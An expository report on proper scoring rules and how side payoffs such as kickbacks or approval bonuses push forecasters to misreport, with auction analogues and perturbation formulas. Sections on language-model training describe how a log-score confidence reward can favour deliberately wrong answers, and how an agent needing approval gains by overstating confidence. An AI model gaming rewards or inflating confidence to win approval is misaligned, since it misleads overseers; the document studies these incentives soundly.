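# Whether a proper scoring rule keeps a forecaster honest when the same report also affects other payoffs

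## What does a proper scoring rule promise, and what does it assume?

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. If a forecaster says there is a 70% chance of rain, the rule turns that probability and the actual weather into a number, which may serve as a mark or a payment. Meteorologists use scoring rules to check their forecasts, experimental economists use them to find out what their subjects believe, and some prediction markets (markets where people trade on future events) use them to operate. Statisticians call a rule proper if forecasters can get their highest expected score by stating the probability they actually hold.

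That guarantee covers only the score. Many forecasters' reports also affect a bonus, a client's decision or their own reputation, and these forecasters may do better overall by reporting a number that differs from what they believe. How far the guarantee holds in such cases is a question for both forecasting and mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for people who hold private information.

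Concern about shading dates back to the first proper scoring rules. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, described forecasters who "hedge" because they find it easier to work out which forecast the grading system will reward than to work out the weather. Brier proposed grading by squared error so that the system would not push forecasters in any undesirable direction.

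### Two rules that reward the truth

Take an event that either happens or does not. The forecaster holds a belief p, the probability he or she really assigns to it, and states a report r, which may or may not equal p. A scoring rule S pays S(r,1) if the event happens and S(r,0) if it does not. By the forecaster's own lights the expected score is

p·S(r,1) + (1 − p)·S(r,0).

The rule is proper if reporting r = p maximises the forecaster's expected score for every belief p, and strictly proper if r = p is the only maximiser. Border points out in *Convexity and incentive design* that a flat fee is proper, because a forecaster who earns the same whatever happens has no reason to lie. It is not strictly proper, because he has no reason to tell the truth either.

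The Brier score, written as a reward, is S(r,1) = −(1 − r)² and S(r,0) = −r². (Brier added up the errors on "rain" and "no rain", so his figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice these.) The expected score is −p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r². Its derivative with respect to r is

2p(1 − r) − 2(1 − p)r = 2(p − r),

which is positive when the report is below the belief, negative when it is above, and zero only at r = p. So the truth is the single best report.

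The other standard rule is the logarithmic score, S(r,1) = ln r and S(r,0) = ln(1 − r). The derivative of the expected score is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which simplifies to (p − r)/(r(1 − r)). This is again positive when r is below p and negative when r is above it, so the expected score is highest at r = p. Under the logarithmic score, someone who reports 0 for an event that then happens has an infinite loss, while the worst Brier loss is 1.

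Suppose the belief is 0.6. Under the Brier score the forecaster expects the following losses.

| Report | Loss if it happens | Loss if it does not | Expected loss | Extra loss from misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

Under a squared-error score, a forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.6 and reports it honestly expects to lose 0.24, because the event is uncertain. Exaggerating to 0.7 adds only 0.01 to the expected loss. Exaggerating three times as much, to 0.9, adds 0.09, which is nine times the penalty.

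Not every sensible-looking formula is proper. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, contrasts proper scoring rules with one that pays r if the event happens and 1 − r if it does not. For a forecaster whose belief is 0.6, the expected payment is 0.6r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.4 + 0.2r, which is highest at r = 1. An honest report of 0.6 earns 0.52 in expectation, while a report of 1 earns 0.60. Anyone whose belief is above one half should therefore report 1, so the report reveals little more than which outcome the forecaster thinks is more likely.

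### The generator and the price of a lie

In 1971, the statistician Leonard Savage published an explanation of why some formulas work and others fail, which Healy presents using a menu of bets. Suppose a forecaster can choose either $100 if it rains or $100 if it stays dry. Someone who believes the probability of rain is 0.6 values these bets at $60 and $40 and takes the first, which reveals only that the belief is at least one half. If the menu also includes a sure $75, people above 0.75 still take the rain bet, people below 0.25 take the dry bet, and everyone in between takes the sure money. Each extra bet can narrow the range further, and with a suitable bet for every probability, the choice reveals the belief exactly. A strictly proper scoring rule is such a menu, where reporting r means choosing the bet that pays S(r,1) if it rains and S(r,0) if it stays dry.

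Put the belief on the horizontal axis of a graph and the expected payment on the vertical. Every bet is then a straight line, running from S(r,0) at the left edge to S(r,1) at the right. A forecaster with belief p picks whichever line is highest above p. The upper edge of all these lines is a convex curve (one that bends upward), and each line touches it as a tangent. The curve is the rule's generator, G. Its height at p is what an honest forecaster with that belief expects to score:

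G(p) = p·S(p,1) + (1 − p)·S(p,0).

The Brier score has G(p) = −p(1 − p), and the logarithmic score has G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The construction also runs backwards. Choose any convex G and read the payments off its tangents:

S(r,1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and S(r,0) = G(r) − rG′(r).

Averaging these with weights p and 1 − p gives an expected score of G(r) + G′(r)(p − r), which is the height at p of the tangent to G at r. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so no report has a higher expected score than G(p), which the forecaster gets by reporting p. If G is strictly convex, each tangent touches it at only one point, so the rule is strictly proper. *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) gives short versions of this argument and its converse.

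A rule that pays the forecaster whatever a decision-maker gains by acting on the forecast can be proper without being strictly proper. For example, a traveller can ride, which is worth 4 in any weather, or walk, which is worth 10 if the sky is clear and 2 if it snows. If p is the chance of snow, walking is worth 10 − 8p on average, so the traveller should walk when p is below 3/4. If the forecaster is paid whatever the traveller gets, G(p) is the larger of 4 and 10 − 8p, and its graph is two straight lines that meet at p = 3/4. Honesty is optimal, but a forecaster who believes the chance of snow is 0.2 does equally well by reporting 0.6, since the traveller walks either way.

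The theorem took some time to settle. Border finds Brier's argument hard to follow, and credits the statistician I. J. Good with proving that the logarithmic rule is strictly proper. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated the general result in 1956 without a proof, and Hendrickson and Buehler supplied one in 1971. In a letter about that work, McCarthy (1981) described the problem as paying a weatherman so that he will reveal his actual probabilities. He also admitted that the mathematician Gleason had found an error, which McCarthy never resolved, affecting the case of only two possible weathers. That case is the one that matters here, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005) cover it rigorously in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Apart from a technical condition on infinite scores, every proper rule for a yes-or-no event has the form above.

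The generator also puts a price on lying. The score loss is the expected score that a forecaster with belief p gives up by reporting r:

D(p,r) = G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)(p − r).

On the graph, this loss is the vertical gap at p between the curve and the tangent drawn at r. It is a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score it equals (r − p)², which gives the 0.01 and 0.09 in the table. For the logarithmic score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)). With a belief of 0.6, the logarithmic loss is about 0.023 for reporting 0.7 and 0.311 for reporting 0.9.

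The gap grows very slowly near the truth. The tangent at r and the curve have the same slope where they touch, so for a smooth G the expected loss from a small lie is roughly ½G″(p)(r − p)², with no term proportional to r − p. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 0.60 but reports 0.61 worsens their expected score by 0.0001. A side benefit worth 0.001 points would be ten times as large as that loss.

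A designer can choose, within limits, the beliefs at which a rule gives the strongest incentive for honesty. Healy treats G″ as the local strength of the incentive not to deviate. If all payments must lie between 0 and 1, the slope of G must stay between −1 and 1, so G″ can add up to at most 2 over the whole range of beliefs. The quadratic rule has G″ = 2 everywhere, and any other rule within the same limits has a weaker incentive at some belief. The limit doesn't apply to the logarithmic rule, because its payments have no lower bound. Its curvature is 1/(p(1 − p)), which grows without bound near 0 and 1, so it penalizes small errors far more heavily when an event is very rare or nearly certain. Even under this rule, the expected loss from misreporting is zero at the truthful report and has zero slope there.

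### What the guarantee takes for granted

Everything so far assumes that the forecaster values the expected score, that nothing else the forecaster values depends on the report, and that the report cannot change the event.

The first assumption can fail even when the score is the only reward. A forecaster who dislikes risk may prefer a safer report to the one with the highest average score. An evaluator can also break the assumption by accident. Meteorologists often publish a "skill score", which divides the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. That divisor can depend on the outcome, so a unit of raw score can count for more in some outcomes than in others. Gneiting and Raftery note that these ratios are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier skill score the gain from hedging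 fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

The second assumption matters most here. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, calls it "patently false" in many real uses of forecasts. A side payoff, h, is anything of value, other than the score, that depends on the report. The forecaster maximises β times the expected score plus γ times the expected side payoff, where the score weight β and the side weight γ are what a unit of each is worth to the forecaster. Properness guarantees only that the first term peaks at the truthful report. With some side payoffs the total also peaks there, and an exact test identifies them, but there is no general reason to expect this.

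The simplest link is a direct bonus for reporting a high number or a low one. A salesman's commission might rise with the forecast he gives the customer, or an expert might have taken a bribe. The side payoff is a function of the report, so the forecaster knows what each extra point is worth.

Often the outside payoff depends instead on a decision that the report influences. In Boutilier's running example, a mayor must choose between holding a civic ceremony in the park and hiring a banquet hall, and will hire the hall if the forecast chance of rain exceeds some threshold. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the ceremony is held there. The kickback depends only on whether the report exceeds the threshold, so a forecaster whose belief is just below it can collect by slightly overstating the chance of rain, while one who is nearly sure of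 sunshine would have to overstate it by a lot. Boutilier also mentions a member of a hiring committee who misstates the odds that a candidate will accept an offer elsewhere, to steer the committee towards a favourite.

Other people also learn from reports and act on them. A trader who moves the price in one prediction market may profit from the reaction in another, and a customer who claims a particular discount reveals something about his tastes to the seller. In these cases the side payoff depends on what others infer from the report, and therefore on how they expect the forecaster to behave, so no formula fixes it in advance.

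The remaining group consists of prizes and reputations. In a contest that pays only the top scorer, a good score earns nothing unless it is the best, and whether a report wins depends on both the outcome and the rivals' reports. Reputation works similarly when clients remember the one bold forecast that came true.

A stake in the event differs from any of these because, for a given outcome, its value is the same whatever the forecaster reports. The owner of a ski resort, for example, gains from snow whatever probability she states. If snow is worth k to her, her expected total rises by pk for every possible report, so the best report stays the same. Risk aversion can change this, because she may use the score as insurance against a dry winter.

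Forecasts that alter the event break the third assumption, even when there is no side payoff. A forecast of high inflation, for example, may lead people to buy early and push prices up. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models this by letting the true probability move part of the way from p towards the report. Under any strictly proper rule in this model, the honest report is not optimal for any belief strictly between 0 and 1 except 0.5, because the forecaster gains by making the event easier to predict. With the Brier score, a belief of 0.6 and a move of one quarter of the distance, the best report is 0.65. In Chan's second model, a confident forecast moves the probability back towards 0.5, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home on election day. Honesty fails there too, and a fine for detected lies, however large, does not make the honest report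 exactly optimal in either model. This problem is separate from the one side payoffs cause, and the rest of this report assumes that the forecast does not affect p.

### Types, incentive compatibility and equilibrium

Some terms from mechanism design are useful when more than one person is involved. An agent's type is everything relevant that the agent privately knows, such as its beliefs, tastes or outside interests. In Border's example of a seller and a buyer haggling over an object, each one's type is what the object is worth to him. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the agents' messages into an outcome and payments. It is incentive compatible if each agent does best by reporting its type truthfully, usually assuming the others do too. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own. When types are private, a strategy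 specifies an action for every type the agent might have.

A proper scoring rule is an incentive compatible mechanism for a single agent whose type is a belief and who cares only about the score. Wang and Yu point out that scoring rules and mechanisms also share a mathematical structure. Suppose a buyer values an object at b but claims to value it at b′, and this claim gives him some chance of getting the object at some expected price. His expected gain is b times that chance, minus the expected price, so it is a straight line in b. An honest buyer's gain is the upper edge of all such lines, which is again a convex curve, and its slope is the chance of getting the object. A forecaster with a side interest has a type with two parts, a belief and an interest, but reports a single number. The convex-curve argument for scoring rules covers only the belief.

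## Which side payoffs leave the honest report optimal?

A forecaster with a side interest picks the report that maximizes the expected value of β times the score plus γ times the side payoff. This total depends only on her report and on what happens, so it is also a scoring rule. If this combined rule is proper, an honest report is optimal at every belief; otherwise, there is some belief at which she does better by misreporting.

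Write T(r,1) for the total if the event happens and T(r,0) for the total if it does not. By the same theorem that covers ordinary scores, T is proper exactly when some convex function Ψ gives

T(r,1) = Ψ(r) + (1 − r)Ψ′(r) and T(r,0) = Ψ(r) − rΨ′(r).

Boutilier proved the result in this form for an expert who cares about the decision that follows from her forecast. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) proved a version for an agent that earns a score for its stated confidence in a plan and also needs approval to carry the plan out. Both use the result to calculate the payment that would cancel a known interest.

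Whether a side payoff leaves the honest report optimal can depend on its weight. Suppose a forecaster's employer pays her the ordinary Brier score, while a saboteur pays her k times her squared error. Her total is −(1 − k) times the squared error. If k is below 1, honesty is still optimal, but her incentive to be honest is weaker. At k = 1 she is indifferent among all reports. At k = 1.5 she does best by maximizing her expected squared error, so with a belief of 0.6 she reports 0. A side payoff that leaves honesty optimal at every weight must itself be proper, because the score becomes negligible beside it as the weight γ grows.

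For smooth payoffs there is a quick check. The expected score has zero slope at the honest report, so the expected side payoff must have zero slope there too:

p·h′(p,1) + (1 − p)·h′(p,0) = 0 for every belief p between 0 and 1.

This check is necessary but not sufficient. The saboteur's payment passes it for every k, but the honest report is optimal only if Ψ is also convex, and Ψ is concave when k is above 1.

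### A bonus that ignores the outcome

Many side payoffs depend on the report but not on whether the event happens. In Boutilier's example, a weather forecaster gets a kickback from a banquet hall whether or not it rains, and a salesman keeps the commission that an optimistic forecast earned him. We can write such a payoff as h(r), where r is the report. It is harmless if and only if h is constant, and the proof is short.

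Subtract the total for "no" from the total for "yes". The side payoff appears in both, so it cancels:

T(r,1) − T(r,0) = β[S(r,1) − S(r,0)].

For any proper rule, this difference is the slope of the generator, as subtracting the two tangent formulas shows. So the left side is Ψ′(r) and the right side is βG′(r), and the two slopes agree at every report between 0 and 1. A convex function is the integral of its slope, so two of them with equal slopes differ by a constant, and Ψ = βG + c. Putting this back into the formula for T(r,1) gives

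T(r,1) = βG(r) + c + (1 − r)βG′(r) = βS(r,1) + c.

But T(r,1) is also βS(r,1) + γh(r). Therefore γh(r) = c for every interior report.

The argument holds for any proper score and any positive weights. It extends to events with more than two outcomes because adding the same amount to the payoff in every outcome leaves the differences between outcomes unchanged. Under the Brier score, h must take the same constant value at reports of exactly 0 and 1 as it does at reports in between. Under the logarithmic score, an extra bonus for reporting exactly 0 can be harmless, because a forecaster who gives the event any chance would face an infinite expected loss by reporting 0.

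Lovén and Tarkoma reach the same conclusion by another route, which shows more clearly why even a bonus that changes slowly with the report fails. Take the Brier score with β = γ = 1. If honesty is optimal at both p and r, then h(p) and h(r) can differ by at most (r − p)², since otherwise a forecaster with one of these beliefs would do better by reporting the other. Between 0.6 and 0.9, that allows a difference of 0.09. But the same limit applies to every pair of beliefs in between. If we divide the interval into thirty steps of 0.01, h can change by at most 0.0001 per step, or 0.003 in total. With three hundred steps of 0.001, the total is at most 0.0003. This limit on the total approaches zero as the steps get smaller, so h cannot change at all.

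This result assumes that the forecaster could hold any belief. If she could believe and report only 0.2 or 0.8, the honest report would remain optimal even with a bonus of up to 0.36 for the higher report. With beliefs and reports in whole percentages, h could rise by at most 0.01 over the entire scale, so the exception matters little in practice for a forecaster who can make fine distinctions.

A straight-line bonus also gives forecasters a reason to misreport. Lovén and Tarkoma's analysis confirms this, although their abstract singles out approval rules that are not straight lines. With a bonus of 0.1r and the same equal weights, every forecaster whose belief is at most 0.95 reports 0.05 too much. A reader who knows about the bonus can still recover such a belief by subtracting 0.05 from the report.

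### The same proof in an auction

Economists will recognise this as the argument behind payoff equivalence in auctions. Frongillo and Kash (2022), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, put scoring rules and mechanisms under one theorem. An agent of type t reports t′ and receives a payoff A(t′,t), which for any fixed report is a straight-line function of the true type. Truth-telling is optimal exactly when there is a convex G such that

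A(t′,t) = G(t′) + G′(t′)(t − t′).

The proof is the tangent argument for scoring rules, with the type in place of the belief. The slope of G is the difference between the "yes" and "no" payments for a forecaster, and the chance of winning for a bidder.

An auction can give a bidder exactly the same expected payoff formula as a scoring rule gives a forecaster. In one such auction, a buyer who values an object at b faces one rival, whose bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. A buyer who bids b′ wins with probability b′ and pays b′²/2 on average, so her expected gain is b·b′ − b′²/2. A forecaster who reports r can be paid r − r²/2 if the event happens and −r²/2 if it doesn't. If she believes the event has probability p, her expected payment is p·r − r²/2, which is the buyer's formula with p in place of b and r in place of b′. This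 scoring rule is half the Brier score plus a term that her report cannot affect. Frongillo and Kash use this pair to illustrate how to convert a mechanism into a scoring rule.

Roger Myerson showed in 1981 that a mechanism of this type is truthful only if a higher value never lowers the chance of winning. He also showed that the winning chances then determine the expected payments up to a constant. In Border's derivation, a buyer's expected gain equals the gain of the lowest type plus the area under the curve of winning chances. Two auctions with the same winning chances therefore give each type the same expected gain, up to a constant.

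A bonus that doesn't depend on the outcome corresponds to a rebate that depends on the bid but doesn't change who wins. With a rebate of 0.1b′ in the auction above, a buyer who values the object at 0.5 bids 0.6. Myerson's result implies that only a flat rebate of this kind keeps the honest bid optimal, for the same reason that h had to be constant.

Jean-Charles Rochet showed when payments can make honest reporting optimal under an allocation rule if types have several dimensions, such as a buyer with different values for different objects. Such payments exist exactly when no group of types could raise its total value by passing their allocations around in a circle. Frongillo and Kash restate this condition in terms of whether a family of slopes belongs to a convex function. Payoff equivalence then depends on how many convex functions fit those slopes.

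### Side payoffs that do no harm

More side payoffs leave the honest report optimal if they can depend on the outcome. For example, a stake in the event adds k to every "yes" payment, which adds the linear term γkp to Ψ without changing its curvature.

A second proper score on the same report is harmless too. Suppose an employer pays a forecaster by the Brier score, and a website pays her by the logarithmic score for the same published number. The combined generator is a weighted sum of two convex functions, so it is convex, and the penalties for misreporting add up. With equal weights, someone who believes 0.6 and reports 0.7 gives up about 0.033, the sum of the two separate losses. This requires the website to pay according to the score itself, rather than award a prize for the best score on the site.

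In the third harmless case, the report triggers a decision that affects the forecaster, and for every belief the forecaster could report, the decision-maker does what the forecaster would do if they held that belief. The value of the decision to the forecaster is then itself a proper score.

To prove this, let d(r) be the decision that follows report r, and let v(d,p) be the expected value of decision d to a forecaster with belief p. By assumption, d(p) is the decision she likes best at p. If she reports r instead, she expects v(d(r),p), which cannot exceed v(d(p),p), so no report beats the honest one. Each decision works like a bet in Savage's menu, and Boutilier shows that the resulting generator is convex and piecewise linear, as it was for the traveller choosing between riding and walking.

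Suppose the mayor's weather forecaster has no kickback but will be a guest at the ceremony. The park is worth 10 to her if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, while the hall is worth 6 either way. If the chance of rain is p, the park is worth 10(1 − p) on average, so she prefers the hall once p exceeds 0.4. If the mayor also switches to the hall at 0.4, she has nothing to gain from lying. For example, if she believes the chance of rain is 0.3, an honest report gets her the park, worth 7 on average, while a report above 0.4 gets her the hall, worth 6. This holds even if the mayor's stakes are a thousand times larger than hers, as long as they both prefer the park below 0.4 and the hall above it.

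Boutilier concludes that an expert with fully aligned interests needs no compensation. As in the traveller's case, the expert loses nothing by telling a lie that leaves the decision unchanged, but adding any strictly proper score deters those lies too.

A small disagreement about the threshold can matter a lot. If the mayor switches at 0.5 instead, a forecaster who believes 0.49 gets the park, worth 5.1 to her, by reporting honestly, but can get the hall, worth 6, by reporting slightly over 0.5. That lie worsens her expected Brier score by about 0.0001, so β would have to be about 9,000 to deter it. At a belief of 0.499, β would have to be about 990,000. The required β grows without limit as the belief approaches 0.5, so no finite weight deters every forecaster just below the threshold.

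### The Perturbation Lemma

Lovén and Tarkoma collect the negative results for payoffs of the form h(r) in their three-part Perturbation Lemma. The lemma assumes a strictly proper score whose generator has positive curvature, a belief strictly between 0 and 1, and a side payoff with no jumps or corners.

1. If the honest report is optimal for every type and at every positive side weight γ, then h is constant across all honest reports.
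2. If h has a non-zero slope at a type's honest report, that type misreports at every positive γ, however small.
3. If h has zero slope at a type's honest report but is higher somewhere else, that type misreports once γ exceeds some finite threshold, which differs from type to type. This part also needs h to have a second derivative near the honest report.

Suppose an approval bonus is 0 for reports up to 0.7, rises smoothly to 1 at a report of 0.8, and stays there. For someone who believes 0.75, the bonus is rising at the honest report while the expected score has zero slope, so a slightly higher report increases the total payoff at any positive γ, as described in the second part. Someone who believes 0.6 gains nothing from a tiny exaggeration because the bonus is flat there. Getting the full bonus requires a report of 0.8, which worsens the expected Brier score by 0.04, so this person certainly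 misreports once γ is more than 0.04 times β. At a belief of 0.3, reporting 0.8 worsens the expected score by 0.25, so it takes a larger γ to be sure of misreporting. Someone who believes 0.9 already gets the full bonus with an honest report, and so stays honest.

The first part holds because, if one type's honest report earns less side payoff than another's, the first type can imitate the second. The resulting loss in score doesn't depend on γ, so a large enough γ makes the imitation worthwhile. This part is weaker than the constancy result above, which needs honesty at only one value of γ and which Lovén and Tarkoma prove separately. They also note that the converse of the first part fails. If beliefs always lie between 0.1 and 0.9, h can be constant over that range but include a bonus for reports above 0.9. That bonus can make misreporting worthwhile, since a forecaster who believes 0.9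 loses only 0.01 in expected score by reporting 1.

Lovén and Tarkoma describe the first two parts as a special case of Boutilier's characterisation and present only the third as their own refinement. They also cite Othman and Sandholm, who showed that acting on a report can destroy properness in decision markets, and Chen and colleagues, who found that strict properness there requires giving every option some chance of being chosen. These two results are less closely related because, as Boutilier points out, the experts in these models have no stake in the decision, and the difficulty is that nobody observes what would have happened under the options not taken. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) traces its own version of the perturbation result to the convex characterisations of Savage and of Schervish. That seems right, since the constancy proof uses little beyond the generator.

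### Paying for a correct answer and an honest confidence

So far the forecaster has taken the event as given. An agent that answers a question and then states its confidence chooses the event, because the score depends on whether its own answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Beyond Binary Rewards* for language models trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high reward. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which favours guessing and gives no reason to admit doubt. They subtract a Brier penalty on the stated confidence.

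Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence r. Once the answer is fixed, the reward for correctness is just a stake in the event, so the best confidence is r = p. The expected Brier penalty is then p(1 − p), and the expected total is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the reward is highest for the answer most likely to be correct, stated with its true probability.

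That result was not guaranteed. A proper scoring rule on its own gives the highest expected score for events that are easy to predict, and a deliberately wrong answer is very easy to predict. A model could give an absurd answer, state a confidence of 0 and receive no penalty. The reward for correctness has to outweigh this incentive, and it may not under the logarithmic score, where the expected total is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

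| Chance the answer is correct | Expected total, Brier | Expected total, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

If the best available answer has an even chance of being right, giving it honestly earns −0.19 under the logarithmic score, while giving an answer known to be wrong earns 0. The honest attempt is better only when its chance of being right is above about 0.65.

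If a correct answer earns λ, the expected total under honest confidence is λp + G(p). Damani and colleagues' general condition is that the slope of this total, λ + G′(p), must never be negative. The Brier slope is 2p − 1, which is never below −1, so λ = 1 is just enough. The logarithmic slope is ln(p/(1 − p)), which falls without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite λ works for every p. A larger λ still shrinks the problem; with λ = 5, a known wrong answer beats an honest attempt only if the attempt has less than about a 2% chance of being correct.

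In their main experiment, they trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the key paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. As the algebra suggests, the Brier penalty barely reduced accuracy. The model trained with it answered 62.1% of the test questions correctly, against 63.0% for one trained on correctness alone. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On other sets of questions the error was 0.21 instead of 0.46, so its stated confidence was still well off outside the training task.

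Later work, such as *RL-ARC* (2026), still uses correctness minus the Brier penalty as the reward. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, points out that with λ = 1 the lowest reward for a correct answer equals the highest reward for a wrong one. It tries giving the Brier penalty a weight of one third instead. The expected reward becomes (2p + p²)/3, which makes the most difference on hard questions. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 2% adds only 0.0003 to the expected reward under equal weights, but about 0.0068 with the lighter penalty.

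## How far does the report move, and can a larger score restore honesty?

A bonus that varies with the report will make some forecasters misreport, but the misreport may be too small to matter. Its size depends on how steeply the bonus rises and how sharply the score penalizes errors.

Suppose a forecaster with belief p receives a bonus h(r) whatever the outcome. Compared with the score she would expect from an honest report, her total is γh(r) − βD(p,r), where D is the score loss. Differentiating D(p,r) = G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)(p − r) with respect to r leaves only G″(r)(r − p), because the two terms in G′(r) cancel. If her best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the bonus and score are smooth there, the total has zero slope at that report. So βG″(r)(r − p) = γh′(r), or

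r − p = γh′(r) / (βG″(r)).

The numerator is the bonus she gains per unit of exaggeration. The denominator is the weight on the score times the score's curvature at the report. A steeper bonus moves the report further from her true belief, while more weight or curvature keeps it closer.

A bonus that rises or falls with the report always shifts the report at least slightly, because the gain from a small lie is proportional to its size while the loss is proportional to its square. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, by Wüthrich, York and Parkes, gives the same explanation for why experts with an interest in a decision can always profit from some small misreport. With a Brier loss of $100 × (r − p)² and a bonus of $20 × r, overstating by 0.01 gains the forecaster $0.20 and costs her $0.01. Overstating by 0.10 gains $2 and costs $1, which is the largest net gain she can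 get. At 0.20 the gain and the loss are both $4, and beyond that she loses money.

### A bonus that rises steadily

The formula gives the same answer. The Brier score has G″ = 2, so the shift is 20/(100 × 2) = 0.10 for every belief up to 0.90. Someone who believes 0.30 reports 0.40, and someone who believes 0.75 reports 0.85. Above 0.90, adding 0.10 would take the report past 1, so everyone reports 1. A forecaster who believes 0.97 gives up $0.09 of expected score to gain $0.60 of bonus.

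The logarithmic score has G″(r) = 1/(r(1 − r)), so the shift depends on the report. At $50 per unit, the logarithmic score is as strict as the $100 Brier score at a report of 0.5. With the same $20 × r bonus, the shift is 0.4r(1 − r). Solving for r gives the following reports.

| Belief | Report under the Brier score | Report under the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.0165 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.151 |
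| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.596 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.927 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.993 |

The two scores lead to almost the same report when the forecaster's belief is near the middle of the range, but under the logarithmic score the shift shrinks as the belief approaches 0 or 1. The shift can still be large relative to the belief. A forecaster who believes 0.01 reports a probability about 65% too high, and an insurer who set flood premiums in proportion to that report would overcharge by the same percentage.

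The protection near 0 also disappears if the bonus is steep enough. With a bonus of $100 × r, a forecaster who is certain the event will not happen does best by reporting 0.5. She loses $50 × ln 2, or about $35, on the score and gains $50 from the bonus.

### Undoing the shift

A reader who knows the bonus and the score can run the formula backwards:

p = r − γh′(r) / (βG″(r)).

Under the Brier score with the $20 × r bonus, the reader again recovers the forecaster's belief by subtracting a constant, here 0.10, from any report below 1. Under the logarithmic score, the reader subtracts 0.4r(1 − r), which turns a report of 0.596 back into 0.50. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that the method also works for curved bonuses, provided the bonus is smooth at the best report and that report is not at an end of the scale. For example, a bonus of $20 × r² with the $100 Brier score leads forecasters to report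 1.25 times their belief, for beliefs up to 0.8. The reader can recover the belief by multiplying the report by 0.8.

A misleading report can still be fully informative, but to recover the forecaster's belief from it, the reader must know how much the forecaster cares about the bonus relative to the score. If the reader thinks the bonus is $20 × r and it is really $10 × r, he subtracts 0.10 when he should subtract 0.05, and his estimate of the belief is 0.05 too low. Even if he knows the bonus is $20 × r, he can't recover the exact belief from a report of 1 under the Brier score, because everyone with a belief of 0.90 or more reports 1.

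### A bonus for clearing a bar

Suppose instead that the forecaster receives $4 for any report of at least 0.70 and nothing for a lower one. The bonus is flat on both sides of that threshold, so the first-order condition doesn't show whether earning it is worthwhile. The forecaster has to compare her honest report with one that earns the bonus. If her belief p is below 0.70, the cheapest report that earns the bonus is exactly 0.70, which costs her $100 × (0.70 − p)². That is less than $4 whenever p is above 0.50.

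Everyone with a belief between 0.50 and 0.70 therefore reports exactly 0.70, and everyone else reports honestly. A forecaster whose belief is exactly 0.50 is indifferent between the two. A forecaster who believes 0.69 raises the report by only 0.01, while one who believes 0.51 raises it by 0.19.

No correction can tell these forecasters apart, because they all report the same number. If beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a fifth of all forecasters report 0.70, and the reader can infer only that their average belief is 0.60. The reader can still see that something is wrong, because there are no reports between 0.50 and 0.70 and many at exactly 0.70.

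How far the pool extends below the bar depends on the scoring rule. Under the $50 logarithmic score, a $4 bonus for reporting at least 0.70 pools beliefs from about 0.51 up to the bar, much as the Brier score does. The logarithmic score is stricter when the bar is 0.95, and its pool starts at about 0.84, compared with 0.75 under the Brier score.

### General formulas for small side payoffs

The first-order condition has the unknown report on both sides. For a small side payoff, Lovén and Tarkoma give an approximation that uses only the true belief. In the terms used here, for a single probability, it is

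r − p ≈ γh′(p) / (βG″(p)), with an error of order γ².

The expected score that the forecaster gives up is

γ²h′(p)² / (2βG″(p)), with an error of order γ³.

With a bonus of $20 × r and a $100 Brier score, these formulas give a shift of 0.10 in the report and a loss of 400/400 = $1 in expected score. Both values are exact here. Halving the bonus halves the shift and reduces the loss to a quarter.

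Their full version covers reports made up of several numbers, such as a set of probabilities for different events. Write ∇h for the list of slopes of the side payoff, one for each number, and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted score loss, both taken at the honest report. Then

shift = γH⁻¹∇h + terms of order γ²,

forfeited score = ½γ²∇hᵀH⁻¹∇h + terms of order γ³.

The matrix matters because a bonus tied to one reported probability can change the others. If a forecaster divides 100% among sun, rain and snow, a bonus for reporting a high chance of rain also lowers the chances she reports for sun and snow.

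The formulas require the honest report to lie inside the permitted range, which must be closed and bounded. The expected score must be continuous over that range and have three continuous derivatives near the honest reports, with strictly positive curvature. The side payoff must have two continuous derivatives, so the formulas don't cover the $4 bonus for clearing a bar.

A strictly proper score can fail the curvature condition. The generator G(p) = (p − 0.5)⁴ is strictly convex, but its curvature is zero at 0.5. With a score weight of $100, a bonus of only $1.20 × r moves the report from a belief of 0.5 to 0.6. A bonus a thousand times smaller still shifts the report by 0.01, because the shift is proportional to the cube root of the bonus.

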